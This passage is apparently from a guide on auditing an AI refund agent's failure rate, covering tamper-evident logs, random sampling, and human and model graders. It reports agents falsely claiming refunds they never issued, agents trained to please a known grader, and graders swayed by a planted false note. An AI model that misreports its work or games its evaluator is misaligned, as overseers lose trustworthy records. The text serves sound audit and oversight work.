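The ledger does not cover the other 158,800 conversations, which ended without a refund and may include wrong refusals. For those, the retailer needs its own count of conversations. If the vendor hosts the chat window, the retailer's website can log a reference number each time a customer opens it, and the retailer can match those numbers to the vendor's logs.

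Checking that each log contains the expected steps is less reliable than comparing it with a second record. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) tested both methods by deleting every tool call from the records of 48 runs. Comparison with a second record caught all 48 deletions, while a check for required tool calls caught only 24, because the other runs had not needed any tools. Many of the refund agent's conversations don't need tools either, because the agent can answer questions about the policy without them.

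### Tamper-evident logs

Even a log that matches the ledger in April is poor evidence in a dispute in October if the vendor could have edited it over the summer. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable. It relies on hashes, short codes computed from data in such a way that changing even one character produces a different code. A typical version, close to the one in *aiAuthZ* (2026), works as follows:

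1. The logging system gives each new entry the next number in a sequence.
2. It computes a hash from the entry's contents, its number and the previous entry's hash, and stores the result with the entry.
3. Every hour, say, it sends the newest hash to an outsider, such as the retailer or a public timestamping service.
4. An auditor later recomputes all the hashes from the first entry onward and compares the result with the hashes the outsider holds.

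If the vendor changes a logged refund from $400 to $40, that entry's hash no longer matches its contents. The vendor can recompute the hash, but every later hash depends on it, so the vendor must recompute those as well. The chain is then consistent again, but the recomputed hashes don't match the ones the retailer received.

The third step is essential because without it, a vendor that controls the whole log can rewrite it from any point undetected. Even with it, the vendor can change entries made since it last sent a hash, which is a reason to send hashes often. The vendor could also keep two chains and give the retailer a hash from one and the auditor a hash from the other. The logs that track websites' security certificates face the same risk, and *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a defense developed for them, in which several independent witnesses must sign each hash before anyone accepts it.

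None of this shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded every event. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one agent's records, then made its software leave out a reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification all 28 times. Designers of such systems sometimes acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. A vendor that describes its "tamper-proof logs" when asked about missing runs hasn't answered the question, and the retailer should ask which record of the same events is written by someone other than the vendor.

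### Privacy and what it costs an audit

A complete record of refund conversations contains names, addresses, order histories and whatever else customers choose to mention. Tool calls can spread this data further. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) found that many agents did not refuse to process highly sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers, through third-party tools. A log of those calls would also contain the numbers.

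Much of the checking needs little personal data. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields needed to decide whether the claim is true. Matching refunds with the ledger takes the refund's reference, order number, amount and time, and the agent's account. The conversations can stay in separate storage with tighter access, as OpenTelemetry suggests for sensitive data.

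Judging whether a refund was right is harder without the conversation. If the retailer redacts the records before giving them to an outside auditor, it may remove facts that decide a case, such as a medical reason for returning an opened product. Replacing each customer's name with a consistent code lets the auditor still see whether the same customer came back within 7 days. Whoever redacts the records should also report how many runs lost a field the auditor needed, because the auditor can't draw a conclusion from those runs.

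Deleting old data has a similar drawback. *aiAuthZ* describes a design that lets the operator erase the sensitive contents of old entries while keeping the hash chain verifiable. An auditor can still confirm what the agent decided, but can no longer judge whether the decision was correct. The retailer should finish grading a month's runs before their contents expire.

In an on-site review, the auditor reads full records on the retailer's or vendor's premises and takes no copies. This preserves the detail, but the auditor can review fewer runs, and nobody else can easily repeat the work. If the auditor uses the vendor's system, the vendor can see which runs the auditor opens. The auditor also needs to bring the payment ledger. Without it, the auditor can establish only what the vendor's records contain.

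Aggregate analysis reveals the least about customers. The auditor submits a question and receives only counts, such as the number of refunds by size and payment type. From these, the auditor can discover that the ledger and the logs differ by 300 refunds, but cannot check whether any particular refund was correct. An error rate obtained this way therefore depends on the judgment of whoever labeled the errors. Privacy rules also often suppress small groups, which may hide ten fraudulent refunds of $2,000 in a month.

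## Drawing a sample of production runs

Even with a complete list of March's 200,000 runs, the retailer cannot read them all, because at ten minutes each that would take one person about 33,000 hours. It can instead run a sampling audit, in which a grader (a person or a model) judges only runs drawn at random from the month. For the refund agent, a failure is a wrong refund as the contract defines it, including a wrong refusal.

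### The procedure

1. The retailer fixes the population in writing: every conversation that a customer opened with the agent from March 1 to March 31.
2. After the month closes, the retailer freezes the list. It gives each run a row number and records a hash of the list and of every run's record.
3. The retailer and the vendor roll dice on a video call to produce a seed, the number that starts a random selection program. The program turns the seed into, say, 3,000 row numbers.
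4. The retailer retrieves the full record of every drawn run and checks it against its hash. If the vendor holds the records, it gets one day to deliver them.
5. The retailer calculates the failure rate twice, first leaving out any runs that nobody can produce and then counting each of them as a failure.

The dice must be rolled after the list of runs is frozen. A vendor that knew the seed earlier could work out which rows the program would pick and put easy runs there. Election officials follow the same order. Votebeat (2022) reports that when Pennsylvania audited its 2022 election, state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice on a live webcast after the counties had cataloged their batches of ballots. In Orange County, California, members of the public help to roll the dice. According to the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, observers can reproduce the sample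 by combining the published seed with the list of ballots. The vendor should also be able to reproduce the sample of runs. There should be only one roll, because anyone who can roll again can keep going until they get a sample that suits them.

The fifth step can change the result. Suppose 12 of the 3,000 runs are missing and the other 2,988 are correct. The failure rate is zero on the first calculation and 4 in 1,000 on the second, which counts the missing runs as failures, so the retailer can't yet conclude that the agent meets its limit of 1 in 1,000. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, has a similar rule in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. Auditors who can't examine an item when testing a company's controls should ask why, and should ordinarily count it as a failure.

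The same treatment works for runs that never reached the list. Bañuelos and Stark proved this for risk-limiting audits in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012). In these audits, officials check random ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. If the list of ballots may be incomplete, officials can set an upper limit on how many were cast, number the ballots up to that limit, and draw from those numbers. They need to assume the worst only about ballots they draw but cannot find.

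Suppose the vendor's logs cover 199,700 conversations but the retailer's own website counted 200,000. The retailer would draw numbers from 1 to 200,000 and count any number above 199,700 as a failed run. A sample of 3,000 would include about four or five of those, so the vendor gains nothing by leaving bad runs out of its logs. The method depends on a good independent count. Bañuelos and Stark acknowledge that it does not help if the upper limit on the number of runs is too high.

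### What a clean sample can rule out

If the agent's true failure rate is p, a randomly drawn run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of samples of this size would be clean. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, so the limit is close to 3/n for samples of more than about 30 runs.

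| Clean runs | Failure rates ruled out | Grading time at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Above 11.3% | 4 hours |
| 60 | Above 4.9% | 10 hours |
| 300 | Above 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | Above 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 50,000 hours |

Accountants often test a control on 25 items, which is far too few for the refund agent. An agent that got 1 refund in 10 wrong would have a 7% chance of passing such a test. The PCAOB's standard gives an example with 60 items, no failures and a tolerable failure rate of 5%, which matches the second row. The sample in the last row is too large for this retailer, which would have to grade every conversation for a month and a half.

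The total number of runs hardly affects how many need to be sampled. A retailer with 2 million conversations a month would need the same 3,000 runs, and one with 20,000 would need only slightly fewer. The strength of the evidence therefore can't be judged from a vendor's offer of "a 1% sample" alone. A 1% sample of 200,000 runs is 2,000 runs, and a clean result would rule out only rates above 1.5 in 1,000.

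All these limits assume that graders notice every failure in the runs they read.

### What happens when failures turn up

If even one of the 3,000 runs fails, the sample no longer supports the vendor's claim. The retailer then needs a sample large enough that an agent failing at exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of producing so few failures. That means about 4,750 runs if the whole sample contains one failure, and about 6,300 if it contains two.

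The retailer should settle the sample size and the number of failures it will allow before drawing any runs. If it starts with 3,000 runs and adds more whenever a failure appears, a bad agent gets extra chances to pass. An agent that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing a fixed test of 3,000 runs with no failures allowed. If the retailer extends the sample to 4,750 after one failure and to 6,300 after two, that chance rises to about 9%. Similarly, the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25* (2023) requires the state to publish the risk limits for its election audits at least 32 days before election day. A risk limit caps the chance that an audit lets a wrong result stand.

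The larger fixed sample is also fairer to the vendor. Suppose the agent fails in 1 run in 2,000, half the failure rate the vendor claims. It has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the retailer instead grades 6,300 runs and allows up to two failures, the agent's chance of passing rises to 39%.

A sample can fail to support a claim without refuting it. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 runs will contain three failures on average, and quite often five or six by chance. Only seven or more would be unlikely enough to refute the claim at the same 5% standard. With one to six failures, the retailer can't conclude either way. The contract should specify what happens then, such as a larger sample the following month at the vendor's expense.

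### Sampling expensive refunds separately

With a simple random sample, graders spend most of their time on questions about late parcels. If requests about orders over $500 make up 2% of traffic, 3,000 random runs will include only about 60 of them. The retailer can instead divide the list into groups, called strata, and draw from each separately.

Suppose it draws 1,000 high-value runs and 1,000 ordinary ones, and finds 20 failures among the first and 1 among the second. The failure rates are 2% and 0.1%. To get the overall rate, the retailer weights each by its share of traffic:

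0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.138%, or about 0.14%

Pooling the results gives 21 failures in 2,000 runs, or 1.05%, which is more than seven times too high because it assumes that half of the retailer's customers were asking about expensive orders. March had 4,000 high-value runs, so each one in the sample represents 4 runs, while each ordinary run in the sample represents 196. The retailer should expect about 80 + 196 = 276 failures for the month, not the 2,100 that pooling implies. The PCAOB's standard likewise requires auditors to project each group's errors separately and then add them up.

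A vendor could deliberately sample too few expensive orders. If those orders fail more often, the agent will look better than it is, so any reported overall rate should come with the sample size, number of failures and share of traffic for each stratum.

The estimate of 0.14% is above 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't refute the vendor's claim, because most of it comes from one ordinary run and combining the 95% ranges for the two strata gives about 0.03% to 0.6%. The evidence on high-value orders is much stronger. The contract allows at most five errors over $500 in a month, and the sample already contains 20 failures on expensive orders. If at least six of those were errors over $500, the agent has broken the limit, without any weighting. A retailer that mainly wants the overall rate should have its graders spend most of their time on ordinary runs, which carry 98% of the weight.

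The retailer should define the strata by the order value recorded in its own database. If it used the amount refunded, a request about an expensive order that the agent wrongly refused would be placed in the ordinary stratum because nothing was refunded.

### Repeat customers, seasons and rare disasters

The formula for a clean sample assumes independent runs, but one customer's conversations tend to go right or wrong together, because an agent that misreads an account once will probably misread it again. Drawing individual runs at random from the whole list avoids this problem, because it makes the selections independent. The independence assumption fails if the retailer tries to save time by drawing customers and grading all their conversations.

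A sample of n runs with m conversations per customer gives about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent runs. Here r measures how strongly outcomes for the same customer are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the retailer grades three conversations from each of 1,000 customers. At r = 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 1,500 independent ones, and a sample with no failures rules out only failure rates above 0.2%. At r = 1, they are equivalent to 1,000. Sampling whole days or whole stores causes the same problem, since an outage can affect every run on one afternoon.

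A random sample of runs from March measures the agent's behavior only in March. One fraud ring that opened 150 conversations and won a refund each time would add 0.75 per 1,000 to that month's rate, and April might have no such rings or several. The mix of requests also changes over the year, with late parcels in December and holiday returns in January. The PCAOB's standard recommends a method that can select items from the entire period under audit, which for a yearly review means sampling in every month. Drawing 250 runs a month takes the same work as drawing 3,000 from a single month, but each monthly sample is weak evidence by itself. If the agent failed in 1% of runs in one month, there would still be an 8% chance that 250 runs contained no failure. If the vendor updated the agent during the year, the yearly rate would also combine results from different versions.

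Random sampling is a poor way to look for very rare disasters. If one run in March exposed a customer's payment details, a sample of 3,000 out of 200,000 would have a 1.5% chance of including it. If ten runs each paid $2,000 to a fraudster, the sample would have an 86% chance of missing all ten. Stratifying helps when the retailer has anticipated the kind of disaster. If those ten runs were among the 4,000 high-value ones, a sample of 1,000 from that group would have a 94% chance of including at least one.

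The retailer should examine all of its largest refunds instead of sampling them. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify accepting the risk of sampling. The retailer can also look for problems by reading the runs behind complaints, disputed card payments and repeated refunds to one address. It has to keep those results out of the failure rate because it chose the runs for looking suspicious. PCAOB inspectors choose audits partly by risk, and the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) cautions that their findings therefore do not represent a firm's audits as a whole.

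### Grok's images on X

Outsiders can sometimes run a sampling audit without the company's help, as a nonprofit did with Grok in January 2026. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with a public account on Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, X users gained a way to edit posted images with one click, and many asked Grok to undress the people in photographs. Grok was working as an image tool rather than an agent, but sampling works the same way for agents.

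The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, when Grok produced about 4.6 million images on X. Researchers drew 20,000 of them at random and used an AI tool to find photorealistic sexualized images of people. The tool flagged 12,995, or 65%. Applying that share to the total gives about 3 million sexualized images, or 190 a minute. A separate AI-assisted search, followed by manual review, found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children. Scaling up that count in the same way gives about 23,000.

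Because the sample is so large, chance adds an uncertainty of only about 30,000 images either way to the main estimate. The estimate for children is rougher because it rests on 101 images, and its 95% range is about 19,000 to 28,000. The AI tool's mistakes add more uncertainty to the main estimate than chance does. The tool's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that were flagged correctly with the share of images it should have flagged that it did flag, was 95%. If that score holds for the whole sample, the true total could be from 2.7 to 3.3 million, depending on whether the tool flagged too many images or too few.

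The definition of "sexualized" matters even more. The Center counted sexual poses and sexual fluids, but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so its 3 million include some fairly ordinary bikini pictures. Other outsiders who used different definitions found lower shares. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million in nine days, were sexualized images of women. Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, examined 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. About 81% of those people presented as women, which implies roughly 43% of images, close to the 41% estimate despite the different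 dates and definition. Together, the three counts make it very hard to argue that such images were a marginal use of the feature, although the exact total depends on the definition.

Because the Center did not collect the users' prompts or the original photographs, it could not determine how many of the people pictured had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualized. This limits what the estimate can prove in court. On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits alleging that the companies behind Grok called their products safe while Grok produced sexualized images of nonconsenting adults and children. Robinson (2026), in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*, notes that the 3 million figure was calculated without assessing consent. A company spokesperson said the company acts against accounts that try to defeat its safeguards.

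The estimate also excludes images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. The researchers could draw a sample only because Grok posted its output publicly, and even that access was fragile. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Musk also sued the Center in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Nobody outside the retailer and its vendor can see the refund agent's conversations, so sampling them depends entirely on rights in the contract.

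### How a vendor can game the sample

If the vendor chooses which month to sample, it can choose a quiet one. The dates can matter a lot. For example, Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk promoted the feature on December 31, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. For the refund agent, the vendor may have chosen a quiet month if the retailer's own figures show fewer refund requests or complaints in that month than in the months around it. The retailer can prevent this by sampling every month, or by rolling a die to choose the month after the quarter ends.

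Filtering the list before the draw is harder to detect, because every run the graders read is genuine. The vendor might remove conversations that timed out, or reclassify awkward ones as spam. Signs include gaps in the sequence of conversation numbers, a total below the retailer's own count, and a smaller share of handoffs to staff than the vendor's dashboard shows. The best countermeasure is to keep every conversation on the list, including apparent spam and staff tests. The graders then discard any spam or tests that turn up in the sample and record why, and the retailer draws a few extra runs to replace them.

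Advance notice lets a vendor improve the runs. If the vendor knows that the retailer will sample the second week of March, it can switch to a better model that week or have staff watch every conversation. The retailer should then check whether response times, human interventions or complaints that week differ from those in the weeks on either side. Sampling from the whole month after it has ended gives the vendor no particular week to prepare for.

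A vendor can also repair its records once it knows which runs the retailer has drawn. The accounting firm KPMG did this to the PCAOB, which had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes how the firm obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits to inspect. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB official who brought that year's list. By then KPMG had locked the files for all but two of the audits, and its staff do not appear to have changed any of the files, but they could still use the list to prepare answers to the inspectors' questions.

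In March 2016 another PCAOB employee leaked the names of 13 clients. This time KPMG had issued its audit reports but was still within the 45 days that the rules allowed for assembling the files. KPMG staff reviewed and revised the papers for seven banks on the list. The inspectors then had no comments on how KPMG had audited those banks' general allowances for loan losses, an area they had criticized in previous years. After KPMG reported the misconduct, the PCAOB inspected its audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in that area in six of them. The comparison is rough because the banks were different, but the SEC found that reviewing and revising the papers had substantially improved KPMG's 2016 results. KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for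 Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

The clearest sign that somebody altered the refund agent's records to hide failures is a run that no longer matches the hash taken at the freeze. A modification time later than the draw is also a sign, though a vendor can fake it. If the retailer took no hashes, it can draw a second sample from the same list without warning and require the records within hours. If the second sample has a much higher failure rate than the first, that suggests somebody altered the first set.

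Hashes taken at the end of the month do not protect against changes made earlier, so a vendor could first clean up every run that led to a complaint. KPMG now locks its files within two business days instead of 45. A tamper-evident log that is hashed hourly leaves the vendor at most an hour to alter a run, when it doesn't yet know whether anyone will draw it.

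## Deciding which sampled runs went wrong

If graders notice only 60% of failures, finding none in a sample of 3,000 runs rules out failure rates above about 1.7 in 1,000, instead of the 1 in 1,000 it would rule out if they caught every failure. Graders also mark some good runs as failures, and when failures are rare, this distorts the result more than missed failures do.

The retailer should therefore judge each run by the most reliable evidence available. It should check the system of record first, then apply explicit rules, then ask trained reviewers, and use a model to grade runs only where people can't read enough of them.

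### Records and rules

The payment ledger shows whether a refund happened. A grader who reads only the conversation can easily get this wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers and a program compares the final database with the correct one. In almost half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent claimed to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund.

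Tau2-bench supplies the correct final database for each task, but in production the retailer has to work out what should have happened from its order data and policy. A check can also be too narrow. Reviewers in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) examined test scripts' verdicts on a computer-using agent and found about 35 good runs that the scripts had failed, but no bad runs that the scripts had passed. In one of the good runs, the agent had added a column at position D, but the script looked only at column C. Similarly, a check that looks only for card refunds would fail a run in which the customer asked for store credit.

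An agent can also reach the correct end state while breaking a rule, for example by paying the right refund without verifying the customer's identity. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had a model grade the successful runs of three agents on an earlier version of the same test. Between 27% and 78% of those runs, depending on the agent and the task domain, involved at least one violation. The researchers reread all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed about 94% of them. Few of these flags were therefore false, but the check did not measure how many violations the grader missed. Violations also included misstating the policy to the customer, so not every case involved a forbidden action.

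Rules written as code catch many of these violations with little effort. For the refund agent, a program can check that the amount doesn't exceed the price paid, that the money goes to the original card, and that a refund over $500 has a manager's approval on file. Song (2026) adds a third verdict, "indeterminate", for runs a grader can't decide. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song counts this verdict as a failure for safety rules and reports it separately for quality rules. Song also distinguishes a lookup that found nothing from a lookup that failed. If the delivery company's system was down, an empty tracking record doesn't show that the parcel never arrived. Coded rules miss problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, and they can't easily determine whether a photograph shows a broken lamp.

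Some harms appear only after the day of the run. A customer may keep an item after promising to return it, or a bank may reverse a payment weeks later. The retailer should recheck the sampled runs after, say, 90 days and revise the verdicts, which means keeping those records past their normal deletion date.

### Human reviewers

People can judge the photograph, but they need the order record and ledger as well as the conversation. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports a study at Amazon in which three people rated 150 customer service conversations. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfying and in 57.3% of all 150, so a satisfying rating was no evidence that the agent had done the task.

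Careful reviewers miss defects too. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people separately label 80 conversations with a coffee brand's ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. The second reviewer alone would have missed 7 of the 16 conversations in which either reviewer found a defect.

These two reviewers agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%, which sounds better than it is. Two people who flagged conversations at random at the same rates would have agreed on 74%, mostly because both would have passed nearly everything. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

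kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61

If two reviewers of the refund agent each flagged 1% of runs at random, they would agree on 98% of runs, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero. A vendor that quotes only percentage agreement has therefore given little evidence that its grading is reliable. Kappa can also mislead when ambiguous cases are counted as agreement, as they are in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which reports values of 0.84 to 0.92 between a model grader and a person.

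The retailer can validate its reviewers and a model grader together:

1. Two reviewers grade each run separately, without seeing the vendor's label, the model's verdict or each other's answers.
2. The retailer calculates kappa before anyone discusses the runs.
3. A third person settles the disagreements, and the retailer rewrites any rule that caused several of them.
4. The settled labels become a test set for the model grader. The vendor never sees it.

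In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labeled 100 runs in this blind way, with the same information as the model grader, so that any disagreement reflected judgment rather than different evidence.

Hiding the vendor's labels matters for model graders as well as human ones. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave model graders a single false note presented as coming from an authority. The graders reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, even though they had tools to check the facts and had collected decisive evidence.

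### Model graders on agent runs

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Microsoft researchers Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested several graders against human labels on two sets of runs by a web-browsing agent, one of 140 runs and one of 106. The graders included their own Universal Verifier and two earlier ones, WebJudge and WebVoyager.

| Grader and underlying model | Failed runs it caught (first set, second set) | Good runs it wrongly failed (first set, second set) |
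|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 55%, 40% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 90%, 72% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 78%, 60% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 93%, 74% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 99%, 92% | 32%, 31% |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a failed run, which makes it useful for training agents, but it would be nearly useless for counting rare failures. At the refund agent's volume, a grader that wrongly fails 31% of good runs would flag about 62,000 conversations a month, even if fewer than 200 had gone wrong. Some of that 31% may be judgment calls rather than errors, since the human labelers of the second set agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57). Today's models are stronger than GPT-5.2 and may do better, but when the researchers gave the two older graders a stronger model, both caught more failures and wrongly failed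 more good runs.

After recording their own verdicts on the second set, the human labelers saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning and changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always to "failed". Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures the labelers had overlooked, though some labelers may have deferred to the model. If reviewers record their verdicts before seeing a model's reasoning, the retailer can use that reasoning to check for missed failures and still keep the independent verdicts.

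*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 combinations of grading method and model on 931 phone-agent runs with human labels. The best combination was right on 90.9% of the runs, while pairs of human labelers agreed on 88.4%. But accuracy depends on the question. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a model grader made no errors about simple actions such as taps, but erred on 13% to 16% of questions such as whether the agent had summarized something correctly.

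Advani asked five models to spot runs in which the agent falsely claimed success, using several kinds of prompt. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. The models gave markedly higher completion scores to runs with confident closing language, whether or not the agent had done the work, and this known bias is directly relevant to refunds.

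Evidence that graders favor their own model family is mixed for agent runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compared the same coding runs by agents built on those two models. Both graders preferred their own family's agent in 18% of comparisons, and both preferred the other family's agent in 5%, although on average both favored the GPT-5.5 agent. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), replacing the same-vendor member of a three-model panel had no detectable effect on safety verdicts, but one member has limited influence on a panel. The effect is clearer on single answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that a grader could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass its own failed output than an unrelated model's, even on criteria that a program could check. Voting by several models reduced the bias but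 didn't remove it. The retailer should choose a grader from a different family than the agent's model, since doing so costs little.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the retailer knows how often a grader errs, it can correct the flagged rate. Sensitivity is the share of failed runs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. (Many papers treat success as the thing to detect, which swaps the two.) Flags come from both failed and good runs:

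flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders.

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of runs. The true failure rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 runs, about 114 would fail. The grader would flag about 102 of those and 198 good runs, so about two thirds of its 300 flags would be false.

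This result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is 97.5%, the true rate is 0.6%, and if it is 98.5%, the true rate is 1.7%. Changing the sensitivity from 90% to 80% moves the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.3%. Nearly all runs are good, so a small error in the specificity greatly changes the expected number of false flags, while a similar error in the sensitivity affects only the few bad runs.

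Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty shows how large this effect is. Suppose the model grades all 200,000 runs, and the retailer estimated the specificity from 500 human-labeled good runs. The 95% range for the true rate is then roughly 0 to 2.5%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 500 labels, so grading more runs by machine wouldn't help. To measure the rate to within half a failure per 1,000, the retailer would need nearly 400,000 human-labeled good runs, about two months of traffic. With the correction alone, the retailer can't use a grader like this to test a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 runs.

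The formula cannot correct for a grader that flags nothing, because it would return zero or less. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent whose built-in pass-fail check flagged none of 100 conversations, though human review confirmed 23 defects in them.

A grader's error rates measured on one agent may also be wrong for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three graders of web agents. They recognized 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Such graders would therefore wrongly flag more successful runs from an agent that takes more steps. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that using one set of error rates for two models could reverse which appeared more accurate. The retailer should measure the grader's error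 rates on its own agent's runs, and again after a major update.

### Combining human and machine labels

The retailer can avoid most of these problems by using the model to guide which runs people review. Suppose the model flags 6,000 of March's 200,000 runs. Reviewers then grade a random sample of 1,000 flagged runs and another of 2,000 from the rest.

If 340 of the graded flagged runs failed, the retailer should expect 2,040 failures among all 6,000 flagged runs. If 2 of the graded unflagged runs failed, it should expect another 194 among the 194,000 unflagged runs. The total is 2,234 failures, or 1.1% of all runs, with a 95% range of about 1.0% to 1.4%. If the reviewers had instead graded 3,000 runs drawn from the whole month, the range would have been twice as wide, about 0.8% to 1.6%.

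This estimate doesn't use the grader's sensitivity or specificity. A poor grader makes it less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the human verdicts are right. In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that reusing error rates made the estimate of one agent's success rate wrong by 24.5 percentage points, while combining machine labels with a random human audit kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent. Reviewers need to check unflagged runs too, because otherwise they can't count the failures the grader missed.

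If people have already graded a plain random sample, Fiedler describes a way to add the machine labels afterward:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate in all runs − machine rate in the sample)

The weight λ is usually between 0 and 1, and is larger for better graders. If humans failed 1.2% of the sampled runs, and the model flagged 3.2% of the sample but only 3.0% of all runs, the sample probably contained slightly too many bad runs. With the grader above, the best λ is about one third, which lowers the estimated failure rate from 1.2% to 1.13%. This improves precision as much as adding about 40% more human labels would.

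### When the vendor influences the grading

A vendor that writes the rubric can leave out the failures that matter. The ordering agent's grader shows how, though nobody seems to have designed it to hide defects. Its rubric covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization. In 220 test conversations, the grading model wrote 114 notes describing problems with the cart or the order confirmation, and it scored 113 of them under brand voice. None led to a failing verdict, because the pass-fail check responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests. Comments that describe errors beside a passing verdict are a sign of this problem. The retailer should write the rubric from the contract's definition of a wrong refund.

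A vendor that supplies the grader can try several and keep the most lenient. Wang and colleagues found that graders built on one model tended to fail good runs, while those built on another tended to pass bad ones. The retailer can detect a lenient grader with its private test set, because the grader will miss more of the known failures than the vendor reported.

The vendor can also train the agent to score well with a grader it knows. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent using graders' verdicts as the reward, so the technique is available. Given the bias Advani found, a refund agent trained this way might learn to announce success more confidently. The warning sign is that the grader flags a smaller share of runs while reviewers find as many failures as before and customers keep coming back with unresolved problems. Keeping the grader's instructions private makes such training harder,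 and confident wording doesn't affect the ledger check.

Finally, the vendor can reclassify failures as user error. Separating causes is legitimate, and Rosset and colleagues score each run on both how well the agent worked and whether the user got what they wanted. On one set of 597 tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded on 63.5% by the first score and 39.9% by the second. A vendor that reported only the first would raise its reported success rate by almost 24 points without improving the agent. If a customer mistypes an order number and the agent refunds the wrong order, the retailer should count a wrong refund and record the cause separately. The retailer should be suspicious if the share of failures blamed on customers rises as the failure rate nears the contract's limit.

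## Running the agent in shadow before it can act

A sampling audit finds wrong refunds after the agent has paid them. Before launch, the retailer can run the agent in shadow, feeding it live traffic while staff keep answering customers and none of its actions take effect. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, places shadow tests at the top layer of agent testing because they expose problems that appear only with real data and traffic. The main cost is the computing needed to run the agent alongside the staff.

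1. The vendor freezes the agent, so that its model, instructions and tools stay the same until the trial ends.
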